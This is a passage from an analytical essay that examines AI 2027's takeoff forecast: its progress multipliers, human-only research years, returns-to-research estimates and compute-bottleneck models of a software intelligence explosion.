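The largest factor comes from concentrating a company's chips on its best team. A company today might give that team 20% of its chips. Giving it all of them would not make it five times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote the next experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the team would go about 1.5 times as fast, which is too little to justify stopping everyone else's work. With an SC, the next experiment is ready soon after the last one ends, so giving the team all the chips could make it almost five times as fast.

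Multiplying the factors gives 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10. AI 2027 rounds this to 5 and calls the result a guess. The list of factors leaves out choosing experiments, which a superhuman coder would probably help with a little, and including it would raise the figure. But the same method gives an implausibly high answer for a superhuman AI researcher, so it may be too generous here as well.

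### Three estimates for the superhuman AI researcher

For SAR, which also chooses the experiments, Kokotajlo and Lifland arrived at 417, 26 and 24 by three different methods.

AI 2027 reaches the estimate of 417 by multiplying the superhuman coder's speed-up of 5 by several more factors, including 2 to 8 for the extra thought that so many researchers could give to each decision and 1.5 to 5 for the higher quality of that thought. The 90% interval runs from 130 to 1,900. AI 2027 sets this estimate aside as too high, since surveys pointed to a much lower figure.

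The estimate of 26 begins with a simpler situation, in which everyone at the company works 30 times as fast but the chips run at the same speed. Researchers would then have only a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour they experience. How much this would hold back their work depends on how much they need compute, which AI 2027 estimates using two informal polls.

In a Twitter poll, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times as much compute. The median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times. A Slack poll of AI safety researchers on the same question got six responses, with a median of 1.18 times. The researchers also estimated how fast their work would go if they lost 90% of their compute. The median answer was 60% of its current speed, and answers ranged from 20% to 100%. One person gave two of the six responses, one for theory and one for experiments.

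Kokotajlo and Lifland cut the 60% to 40% because researchers at the leading companies probably depend more on compute than the respondents do. To extend this from a tenfold loss to a thirtyfold one, they raised 0.4 to the power log₁₀ 30 and reported 22%. Thirty times the speed at 22% efficiency gives a multiplier of about 7. The expression actually comes to 26%, which would make the multiplier nearly 8, but this error is small compared with the uncertainty in the 40%.

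AI 2027 multiplies the 7 by three factors to get an estimate for SAR. The first is 3, for having 30 times as many researchers, which the authors reached by brainstorming what the extra people could usefully do. The second is 2.5, for making everyone as good as the best researcher. The third is about a half, with a range of 0.25 to 0.95, for losing the variety of a human staff. The authors describe this third factor as a wild guess. The product is 26, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139.

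The factor of 2.5 comes from a survey by the authors. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary companies, one where every employee was as good as the company's best and one where every employee was as good as its median. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first company, while the authors had expected 4 times. Choosing experiments well accounted for a factor of 3.25. A real company already employs some of its best people, so the authors counted only half of the improvement on a logarithmic scale by taking the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5.

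The estimate of 24 uses interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, which are described in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024, the interviewers asked the researchers to imagine 30 AI copies of every employee, each working 30 times as fast, with compute growing at its usual rate. One researcher thought ten years of progress would then take four or five years, and another thought 60 years of progress would take three. The answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times the normal pace, with a geometric mean of about 5.

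Most of the five researchers named the time experiments take to run as the main obstacle, but they disagreed widely about how much ways around it would help. One expected a 5% speed-up from running experiments at smaller scale wherever possible, while another expected a tenfold speed-up. The interviewers found all five through their own professional networks and thought they were most representative of researchers who expect fast progress.

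Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the figure of 5 because it measured overall AI progress, and only about half of that comes from software. They multiplied again by 2.5 because the interviewees had imagined copies of ordinary colleagues, while a SAR is as good as the best. This gave 24, and they settled on 25.

The agreement between 24 and 26 is weaker support than it seems, because both figures include the same 2.5 from the same eight friends, and only the 26, which is based on the compute polls, includes a penalty for lack of diversity. With the same penalty, the interview-based estimate would fall from 24 to about 12. If neither estimate had the penalty, the figures would be 24 and about 52. The surveys support a multiplier well above 1 and well below 417, but they could easily fit half or twice the 25.

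Forethought's interviews also cast doubt on the figure for the SC. The interviewees separately estimated effects such as fewer bugs and better priorities. Multiplied together, these estimates give an average of about 14, almost three times the interviewees' direct estimates of the overall speed-up. If multiplying such effects always overestimates the total by this much, the SC's 5.8 should be closer to 2. There is no survey to check the 5.8 against.

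### Extending the scale past the best human

SIAR and ASI would be better researchers than any who have existed, so nobody can be surveyed about working with them. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead estimate their multipliers by extending the human range. They expect the choice of experiments to matter most once AI does all the engineering at great speed, so they use the 3.25 for research taste and leave out the rest of the 6.25. A SIAR is two such steps above a SAR, and 3.25² is about 10, so they multiply the SAR's 25 by 10 to get 250 for a SIAR.

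AI 2027 estimates that ASI is 1.25 jumps beyond SIAR, where one jump is the gap between SAR and SIAR. At a factor of 10 per jump, this would multiply the 250-fold speed-up by almost 18. But AI 2027 predicts that returns will have fallen by then, so it multiplies by 8 instead, which gives a 2,000-fold speed-up.

All this depends on how much better AI can become than the best human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI at the limits of intelligence would choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as the best people do. They see no sign of skill levelling off near the top of the human range. They suggest that if there were a thousand or a million Earths, someone on one of them would probably have research taste about ten times better than today's best researcher, and would need a tenth of the experiments to make the same progress. AI designs can also vary in many more ways than human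 brains can.

One of Forethought's interviewees disagreed, saying that many people are already very good at choosing experiments and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could become. Another thought that a few experiments provide most of the value. If so, a researcher who could identify them would gain enormously. Both could be right about different areas of AI research. A survey of how much colleagues differ cannot show how much improvement is possible, because the best of them may already be close to the limit, if there is one.

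In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland raised the team's estimated ratio between the best and the median researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4, after seeing results from a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. In the 2025 calculation, a ratio of 4 would give SIAR a multiplier of 400.

### How long people would need without AI

The human-only years are harder to estimate than the multipliers. The estimate for getting from SC to SAR assumes that the company's researchers can study and improve a superhuman coder but can't use it in their work. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider several possible obstacles to this step.

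AI 2027 gives a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder (SC) is already a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), or very close to one, because people are bad at guessing which skills will prove hard for AI. It gives a 25% chance that the SC lacks only suitable training environments, such as simulated research projects, which people could build in about two years. It gives a 30% chance that these environments would need too much compute until algorithms improve, which would take about five years. The remaining 30% is for a scientific obstacle. For example, learning from few examples might matter in research but not in coding, and current methods might be unable to teach it. AI 2027 guesses five years for this too, because the field has overcome similar obstacles in the past decade.

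They summarise these cases as a 15% chance of no gap and, if there is a gap, a median length of four years, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years.

The estimate for SAR to SIAR comes from a formula that assumes every doubling of the total research done so far improves AI researchers by the same factor. The gap from SAR to SIAR is twice the gap from an automated median researcher to SAR, so crossing it takes twice as many doublings.

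Suppose the field has done 10 years' worth of research, at the 2025 rate, when AI matches the median researcher, and needs another 5 to reach SAR. The total has grown from 10 to 15, or 1.5 times. It must now grow by 1.5² = 2.25 times, from 15 to about 34, which takes another 19 years. (The authors assume that the growth from 10 to 15 raises the progress multiplier about fivefold. Each doubling of total research would then double the multiplier about four times, a number they call *r*.)

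Squaring makes the result very sensitive to the five-year guess, for which AI 2027 gives an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. The formula gives 2.3 years from SAR to SIAR if the guess is 1 year, and about 390 years if it is 25. The published interval for the time from SAR to SIAR is almost the same, at 2.3 to 380 years.

AI 2027 uses the same formula for the step from SIAR to ASI, with a median of 1.5 more jumps. Slightly less than one jump is for surpassing the best people in the whole field, and about half a jump is for extending the ability from AI research to all cognitive work. AI 2027 raises their total from 1.25 to 1.5 to allow for changing returns. The resulting median time is 95 years, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million years. AI 2027 says the upper end is probably too high, but that software improvements could conceivably slow down drastically if nobody adds chips.

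### Converting human-only years to calendar time

On the AXRP podcast, Lifland illustrated the conversion with three years of human work done at five times the speed, which takes three fifths of a year. This slightly overestimates the time, because the AI improves between milestones. The published simulation therefore raises the multiplier exponentially as the work progresses. Between the superhuman coder (SC) and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), the multiplier rises from 5 to 25, reaching about 11 halfway through the work.

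Let the multiplier rise from *a* to *b* while the company does *T* human-only years of research. After a fraction *x* of the work, the multiplier is *a*(*b*/*a*)ˣ. The next small piece of work, *T* d*x*, takes that many years divided by the multiplier. Adding up all the pieces from *x* = 0 to *x* = 1 gives

calendar time = *T*(1 − *a*/*b*) / (*a* ln(*b*/*a*))

For SC to SAR, with *T* = 4, this is 4 × 0.8 / (5 × 1.61), or 0.40 years. The first half of the work takes a little over three months and the second half about six weeks.

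| Gap | Human-only years, with 80% interval | Multiplier | Formula, calendar years | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 (1.5 to 10), or 0 with 15% probability | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The difference in the SC-to-SAR row comes from the 15% chance of no gap. Including that chance lowers the median from about 4 to 3.3 human-only years, and the calendar time to 0.33 years. At the 90th percentile, the formula gives 0.93 years, close to the published 0.95.

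Kokotajlo and Lifland write that they interpolate the multiplier "over time", which could also mean that it rises steadily with calendar time. That reading would shorten the gap from SAR to SIAR to 0.19 years and the gap from SIAR to ASI to 0.11 years, and neither matches the published figures. The forecast also gives 56 years as the upper end of the 80% interval for SAR to SIAR, which is probably a misprint for 5.6. The formula converts 380 human-only years to about 6 calendar years, and the forecast's latest date for SIAR in the same interval is 2034.

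The published medians for the three gaps add up to about nine months, but the median date for ASI is April 2028, thirteen months after the starting point. These figures are consistent because each gap has a small chance of being extremely long, and a long delay in any one of them would postpone ASI. The 80% interval for ASI's arrival runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

### Which inputs matter most

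Hardly any of the inputs are measurements. The SAR multiplier draws on the polls, the interviews and the eight-person survey, and the SIAR multiplier draws on the survey. The factors for the SC, the value of extra parallel labour, the penalty for lack of diversity and all the human-only years are judgement calls. Kokotajlo made some of these estimates and Lifland made others, and the overall forecast is closer to Kokotajlo's view. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition, which they consider unavoidable with so little evidence.

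The intervals are very wide but still leave out part of the uncertainty, because the simulation varies the human-only years from run to run but always uses multipliers of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. The calculation also allows no time for retraining a model with each new method. The team added retraining time to its newer model in 2026, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that this made takeoff somewhat slower.

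Halving all four multipliers exactly doubles every calendar time, because the ratio between *a* and *b* stays the same. SC to SAR then takes 0.8 years, SAR to SIAR 0.6 and SIAR to ASI 0.32. The table shows the effect of halving only some of the multipliers. It uses the median human-only years and leaves out the 15% chance of no gap.

| Multipliers halved | Months from SC to ASI |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3 |
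| SC | 13.0 |
| SAR | 14.0 |
| SAR, SIAR and ASI | 17.3 |
| All four | 20.5 |

The multiplier for SAR affects the timeline most, because it applies at the end of one gap and the start of the next, and because AI 2027 calculates the later multipliers from it. Halving the multiplier for ASI alone adds only about two weeks. If AI 2027 had used the figure of 417 for SAR, which it rejected, and kept the multiplier for SIAR ten times higher, the gap from SAR to SIAR would shrink to less than a week.

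The forecasting company FutureSearch provided an outside check on the first two gaps. Four of its forecasters put the time from SC to SAR at 0.55 years, with an interval from 0 to 2.1. Three of them estimated that SAR to SIAR would take 1 year, with an interval from 0.1 to 2.1, if SAR arrived in 2027. They thought people would need 11.5 years to close this second gap without AI, while Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated 19. Because the forecasters expected less work to take more calendar time, their estimates imply an average multiplier of about 12 for this gap, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 64.

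FutureSearch was answering a hypothetical question. Schwarz's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* reports that FutureSearch's forecasters' own median for the arrival of superhuman coding was 2033. Their estimates suggest that someone can doubt the large multipliers and still expect a takeoff of a year or two.

Changing the estimates of human-only years can cause larger delays. Lifland said on AXRP that these estimates are the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Suppose people would need 10 years instead of 5 to get from an automated median researcher to SAR. Ten years is well within the forecast's range. The formula then gives 60 human-only years from SAR to SIAR and 560 from SIAR to ASI. With the original multipliers and four human-only years from SC to SAR, the whole takeoff lasts 27 months. Doubling this guess delays superintelligence more than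 halving every multiplier does, and the two changes together stretch the takeoff to about four and a half years.

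## Diminishing returns and whether the feedback loop accelerates

AI 2027's guesses about how long AI research would take people working without AI depend on how quickly that research gets harder as it advances. Economists have studied the same problem in other industries, and their model gives a fairly simple condition for whether a software feedback loop speeds up or dies away.

### Why ideas get harder to find

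Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries in a field first. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this effect by splitting growth into the number of researchers and their productivity, meaning how much growth each researcher produces. In every area they studied, the number of researchers had risen a lot and their productivity had fallen sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

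Automated AI research need not slow down just because ideas get harder to find. Ideas for improving chips became much harder to find, but chips still improved on schedule. Over four decades, their density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled only a little over four times, so each doubling of research effort yielded nearly five doublings of density.

Chip research never exploded because denser chips did not produce more chip researchers. Companies and universities had to train and hire every one. Once AI does AI research, however, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at the current pace of efficiency improvements, an automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers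 in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

### The condition for acceleration

The usual model takes its name from the economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors. It relates the growth rate of software to two quantities:

growth rate of *A* = *E*^λ / *A*^β

*A* is the level of software. When *A* doubles, the same result takes half as much computation. *E* is research effort, such as the number of researchers.

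The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers who work at the same time speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. At a λ of 0.7, doubling the researchers makes progress about 1.6 times as fast.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast each time software doubles. A company with a fixed human staff would therefore slow down steadily. To keep a constant pace, it would have to hire more and more people.

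Chan and colleagues assume that once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *E* makes the growth rate proportional to *A* to the power λ − β. Every improvement in software adds researchers, which speeds up progress, but also uses up an idea, which slows it down. If λ is larger than β, the first effect is stronger and growth accelerates. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or *r*, so the loop accelerates only if *r* is above 1. If *r* is exactly 1, software keeps doubling at a constant pace.

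When λ is 1, *r* is also the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. If *r* is 2, the total amount of research must grow by a factor of the square root of 2 for software to double once, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last. But each doubling also doubles the workforce, so the next one takes 71% as long. The table repeats this calculation for other values of *r*, keeping λ at 1.

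| *r* | Work per doubling, relative to the last | Time per doubling, relative to the last | Time for all doublings, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | No limit |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 0.59 | 2.5 |

At an *r* of 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, so progress continues but keeps slowing. At an *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period about nine times as long as the first doubling.

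The length of that period depends on how long the first doubling takes. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months. They chose this figure as a compromise between doubling times of eight months for the efficiency of training language models and less than four months for the efficiency of running them. If the first doubling takes six months, the whole series takes four and a half years at an *r* of 1.2 and 15 months at an *r* of 4.

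Whether *r* is slightly above or slightly below 1 matters less than the word "explosion" suggests. If *r* is 1.2, software has to improve about a millionfold before progress is ten times as fast as at the start, but if it is 4, a twentyfold improvement is enough. A loop with an *r* of 0.7 can still be very fast for a while. If full automation cuts the first doubling from six months to one month, software doubles five times in the first year, compared with twice under human researchers, even though each doubling takes longer than the last.

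*r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down after automation, but not its initial speed. AI 2027 bases the initial speed on its surveys and guesses about the progress multiplier. The rate of acceleration also depends on λ. At an *r* of 1.2 and a λ of 0.5, each doubling takes only 6% less time than the last.

### Where the formula stops working

For any *r* above 1, the formula predicts infinitely good software by a definite date. That can't happen, because there must be a limit to what a given stock of chips can do. Near that limit, extra research achieves almost nothing, so *r* has to fall towards zero. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, build this into their model by subtracting a fixed amount from *r* after every doubling. Progress accelerates until *r* drops below 1, then slows until it stops.

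Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect the limit to lie just above the first fully automated researchers. People were the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, and they are probably not the cleverest possible. Training the first automated researchers will also probably take far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. These are decent arguments that there is some room for improvement, but they don't establish how much.

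The formula also lets any amount of research happen at once. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) points out that with enough researchers, it predicts unlimited progress almost immediately. But experiments take time to run, and some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the level of software limits what additional researchers can contribute, but its parameters are even harder to estimate. The original model was made for whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a hundredfold in a year or two.

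These problems affect the later doublings most. At an *r* of 4, the first five doublings take 93% of the time the formula gives for all doublings. A physical limit reached after those five would greatly reduce how much software improves but barely change when the improvement happens.

### Estimates from the history of software

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the doubling time of research effort by the doubling time of training efficiency. In image recognition, for example, Epoch AI found that the computation needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If research effort doubled every 13 months over the same period, *r* would be 13/9, or about 1.4.

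Efficiency is fairly easy to measure, but nobody has a good record of effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates *r* in five areas of software. For image recognition, it measures effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject. The table gives the paper's results, with central estimates as Eth and Davidson report them.

| Area | Central estimate of *r* | 90% interval |
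|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 | – |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation problem) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles such as 3-SAT | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only one interval lies entirely above 1. The central estimate for chess is not above 1, and chess has the best data, because ratings show how much each new version of a program has improved. Even for chess, Erdil and colleagues could not correct for the possibility that progress attracts effort as well as resulting from it. For example, programmers may join a project because it is going well, and effort and progress would then rise together even if the extra people contributed little.

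Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to language models, the kind of AI that would probably do the research. Their central estimate is 1.9, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. Their new estimates for image recognition and reinforcement learning are lower, with intervals that extend well below 1.

This is the best direct evidence that the loop would accelerate, but it depends on a poor measure of effort. Ho and Whitfill counted papers on language processing, but language models also borrow from other fields. The transformer, for instance, uses residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to work on image recognition. They also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, because they had only an average for the whole period.

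Another estimate of *r* uses OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Compute made up roughly two thirds of the research budget, and if the two are weighted by their shares, total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency improved about threefold a year over the same period. This puts *r* at about 0.96, half the estimate from counting papers and just below the threshold of 1 for accelerating progress.

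The lower figure isn't clearly better. OpenAI also uses ideas from universities and other companies, and Ho and Whitfill think effort has grown more slowly at universities than at AI companies. Including university effort would lower the measured growth in effort and raise *r*. But two reasonable measures of effort give *r* values of 1.9 and 0.96 for the same technology, so the historical data aren't enough to determine whether the loop accelerates.

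### How Davidson's estimate fell from 2 to 1.2

Davidson used returns of this kind in a 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which influenced AI 2027's method. His model covers the whole economy. An AI system's capability depends on its effective compute, and more capable systems automate more tasks. That attracts investment, speeds up chip design and improves software, all of which raise effective compute again. The model's main prediction, as summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, is that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within a year.

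Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Davidson gave a 65% chance that software improvements alone would set off a runaway loop after full automation. His best guess for *r* at that point was 2, but by early 2025 he had lowered it to 1.2.

His paper with Eth shows how much such an estimate depends on adjustments to the data. Eth and Davidson start with the 1.4 for image recognition and the other estimates from Epoch AI. Those figures leave out improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it tools, which combine with better training methods. Including these improvements might double *r*, and new abilities might double it again. Eth and Davidson arrive at a range of 1 to 4, then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers' compute was growing during the period when the historical gains were made.

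Each adjustment alone could move *r* across the threshold, and all of them are rough judgements. Eth and Davidson also try a cruder comparison across all kinds of algorithms. The median type of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. That gives an *r* of about 4, which they treat with even more caution. Nearly half of the types of algorithm in that data hardly improved at all, so a high median return doesn't guarantee a high return on any particular problem.

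High values of *r* have some precedent in technology. Davidson had earlier estimated an *r* of about 7 for computer hardware and 5 for the kind of chip used in AI, though he and Eth think those figures may be somewhat too high.

Davidson and Houlden's later model uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, with a median of 1.2, and gives a probability of about 60% that progress accelerates after the initial jump from automation. The 60% follows from the range, so it summarizes their uncertainty about *r* and is not further evidence for acceleration. They treat equal proportional changes in *r* as equally likely, so *r* is as likely to fall between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. Measured this way, about 58% of the range lies above 1, where progress accelerates.

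*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the economy, uses a similar value, 1.25, based on estimates by Erdil and colleagues. Erdil himself is more sceptical. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, he and Matthew Barnett argue that *r* is probably near or below 1 after allowing for compute and data. They also argue that if *r* starts above 1, it will soon fall, and software efficiency would increase less than tenfold before the explosion ended.

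### AI 2027's implied value of 4

Kokotajlo and Lifland derived their value of about 4 for *r* from their guess that people would need five years to get from an automated median researcher to the superhuman AI researcher. They did not estimate it from historical data. Growth in total research from 10 years' worth to 15 is 0.58 of a doubling, and a fivefold rise in the progress multiplier is 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives about 4.

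If this step takes ten years instead of five, total research doubles exactly once and *r* is 2.3, close to Davidson's original guess. AI 2027's 80% interval of 1 to 25 years corresponds to values of *r* from about 17 down to 1.3. An *r* of exactly 1 would require 40 years. The interval therefore leaves out the case where the loop does not accelerate, although the estimates from chess and from OpenAI's budget both point to that case.

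Kokotajlo and Lifland defend their higher value by arguing that Davidson measures the wrong thing. His estimates mostly come from how much less compute new methods need to match an old system, which they call "measuring down". One could instead estimate how much more compute the old methods would need to match a new system, which they call "measuring up".

The two measures can give very different values of *r*. Suppose a new training method needs half as much compute as the old one to produce a model that writes a decent paragraph, but only a tenth as much to produce a model that can fix a large program. Software efficiency has then doubled once if measured on the paragraph and 3.3 times if measured on the program. Since the amount of research is the same in both cases, *r* is 3.3 times as high by the second measure.

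Davidson multiplies *r* by 2 to allow for this, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think that is too little, because some old methods might never reach the new ability, however much compute they had. They compare this to chess, where Magnus Carlsen would never play as well as the best programs, even with billions of years to study.

The argument shows that efficiency on old tasks misses something important, but it does not support any particular higher number. If an old method could never have reached a new ability, measuring up makes *r* infinite. That reflects how limited the old method was, but it is little help in predicting how soon the next discovery will come. The feedback loop depends on how much more research the new system can do. AI 2027 tries to measure improvement this way, by the value of a researcher's work, but its only data in that unit are survey answers about differences between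 people.

A direct measure of ability might not raise *r*. Ho and Whitfill suggest that AI's intelligence, if someone could measure it, might have grown much more slowly than effective compute. But Chan and colleagues point out that mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, however many there are, so a modest gain in ability could matter more than many extra copies.

Counting gains that appear only in large models also poses a problem. The transformer greatly outperforms older designs when training compute is high, but only slightly when it is low, so measuring at a small scale would miss most of its value. But Davidson, commenting on his own estimates, points out that researchers may have found improvements like this partly because each new generation of chips let them work at a scale nobody had tried before, where easy discoveries remained. He notes that the scale would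 stay fixed in a software explosion.

He uses image recognition to show how much this could matter. OpenAI measured progress towards one fixed level of accuracy, which largely avoids the problem. It found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, compared with every nine months in Epoch AI's study. If research effort grew at the same rate in both cases, the slower doubling would reduce *r* from 1.4 to about 0.8. The two studies cover somewhat different years, so the comparison is rough.

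### The evidence in September 2026

The most recent assessment is a review by Chan and colleagues, which the research organisation GovAI published on September 28, 2026. Its authors include deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They conclude that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion, but warn that the data are limited and the models simplified.

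The review shows that a wide range of experts support this conclusion, but it adds little new evidence about *r*. It relies mainly on Ho and Whitfill's estimates based on paper counts, and its authors include Eth and Davidson. It leaves out the figures from OpenAI's budget, which suggest the opposite.

Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long training efficiency takes to double. After about nine doublings, or 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

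The λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, as though they never duplicated each other's work. Ho and Whitfill themselves call values above 1 unrealistic and hope that the data can be used to estimate the ratio of λ to β, even if not either one separately. But the speed of the acceleration depends on both values, not just their ratio. With the same *r* and a λ of 0.7, the tenfold speed-up takes about 32 months instead of 17.

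Another simplification, starting automated research at today's pace, works in the opposite direction. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could already run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power than current systems. Replacing a few thousand people with a workforce of that size would presumably speed up progress at once, before the feedback loop had any effect.

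The assumption that research effort grows in proportion to software is also uncertain. It holds exactly if better software just reduces the compute needed to run AI, since the same chips can then run proportionally more copies. But the estimates of *r* for AI are based on training efficiency. More efficient training lets a company build a more capable model, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in capability is worth. Chan and colleagues assume the relationship is proportional here too, but call this assumption potentially questionable.

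They list several reasons why the true *r* could be higher or lower than the estimates. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise *r*. Growing compute probably accounts for some of the progress the estimates credit to researchers, and correcting for this would lower it. Counting authors could bias the result either way, depending on which neighbouring fields the count includes and how quickly those fields have grown.

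Better estimates would need data that only AI companies have. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments require these companies to report how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. The division matters because a loop driven by software alone increases only the supply of researchers. In one standard model, holding computing power for experiments fixed would cut Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r* to a third, putting them all below 1.

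## Computing power for experiments as a limit

That cut to a third comes from counting computing power as an input to research alongside labour. Finding out whether a new training method works requires training a model with it, which takes chips. A million AI researchers would have far more ideas than a few thousand people, but they would have to test them on the same chips, some of which would be in use running the AI researchers.

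In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson sets out the sceptics' argument. Researchers can waste less compute and design better experiments, but only up to a point. After that, progress depends on how many experiments the chips can run. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so each advance takes more experiments than the last. On a fixed stock of chips, progress therefore slows however many researchers there are. Davidson thinks this is the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, though it doesn't convince him.

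### How labour and compute combine

The objection depends on how well extra thought can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which appears in a formula called the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

research output = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

*K* is the compute available for experiments, *L* is the labour of people and AI systems, and α is the weight on compute. If *K* and *L* both start at 1, output is the speed of software progress relative to today.

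Suppose the weights are equal, compute stays at 1 and labour grows from 1 to 100. At a σ of 2, ρ is 0.5, so the formula averages the square roots of the inputs, 1 and 10, and squares the resulting 5.5 to give an output of about 30. At a σ of 0.5, ρ is −1, so the formula averages the reciprocals of the inputs, 1 and 0.01, and inverts the result to give an output of about 1.98. Adding more labour shrinks only the 0.01, so output can never exceed 2.

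When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, *K*^α × *L*^(1 − α). Output is then the square root of 100, or 10, and can rise without limit.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | None |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.83 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

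Economists call two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. One study of American manufacturing estimated σ for labour and capital at about 0.7. Researchers at Epoch AI have used that figure to argue that a software explosion would soon stall. Davidson reports that estimates from the wider economy imply ceilings between 2 and 100.

A ceiling doesn't necessarily rule out an intelligence explosion. With a ceiling of 32, a company could still make a year of software progress every eleven or twelve days. But the multipliers in AI 2027 require σ to be fairly close to 1. With equal weights, the multiplier of 25 for the superhuman AI researcher requires a σ of at least 0.82, the multiplier of 250 at least 0.89, and the multiplier of 2,000 for superintelligence at least 0.92.

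The ceiling also depends on the weights, which Davidson sets equal for simplicity. If the weight on compute is two thirds, roughly its share of OpenAI's research budget, the ceiling at a σ of 0.83 falls from 32 to less than 8.

### What the elasticity does to the feedback loop

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when software progress would keep accelerating if AI could do all the labour but the company got no more chips. In terms of the returns to research effort, *r*, there are three cases:

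- If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute, so progress accelerates whenever *r* is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, progress accelerates only if *r* multiplied by the weight on labour is above 1. With a weight of one third, this is the rule that cuts Ho and Whitfill's estimates to a third.
- If σ is below 1, compute eventually limits research effort, so progress keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves.

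Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible, because if ideas got easier to find, a fixed staff of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI.

### An estimate from wages and chip prices

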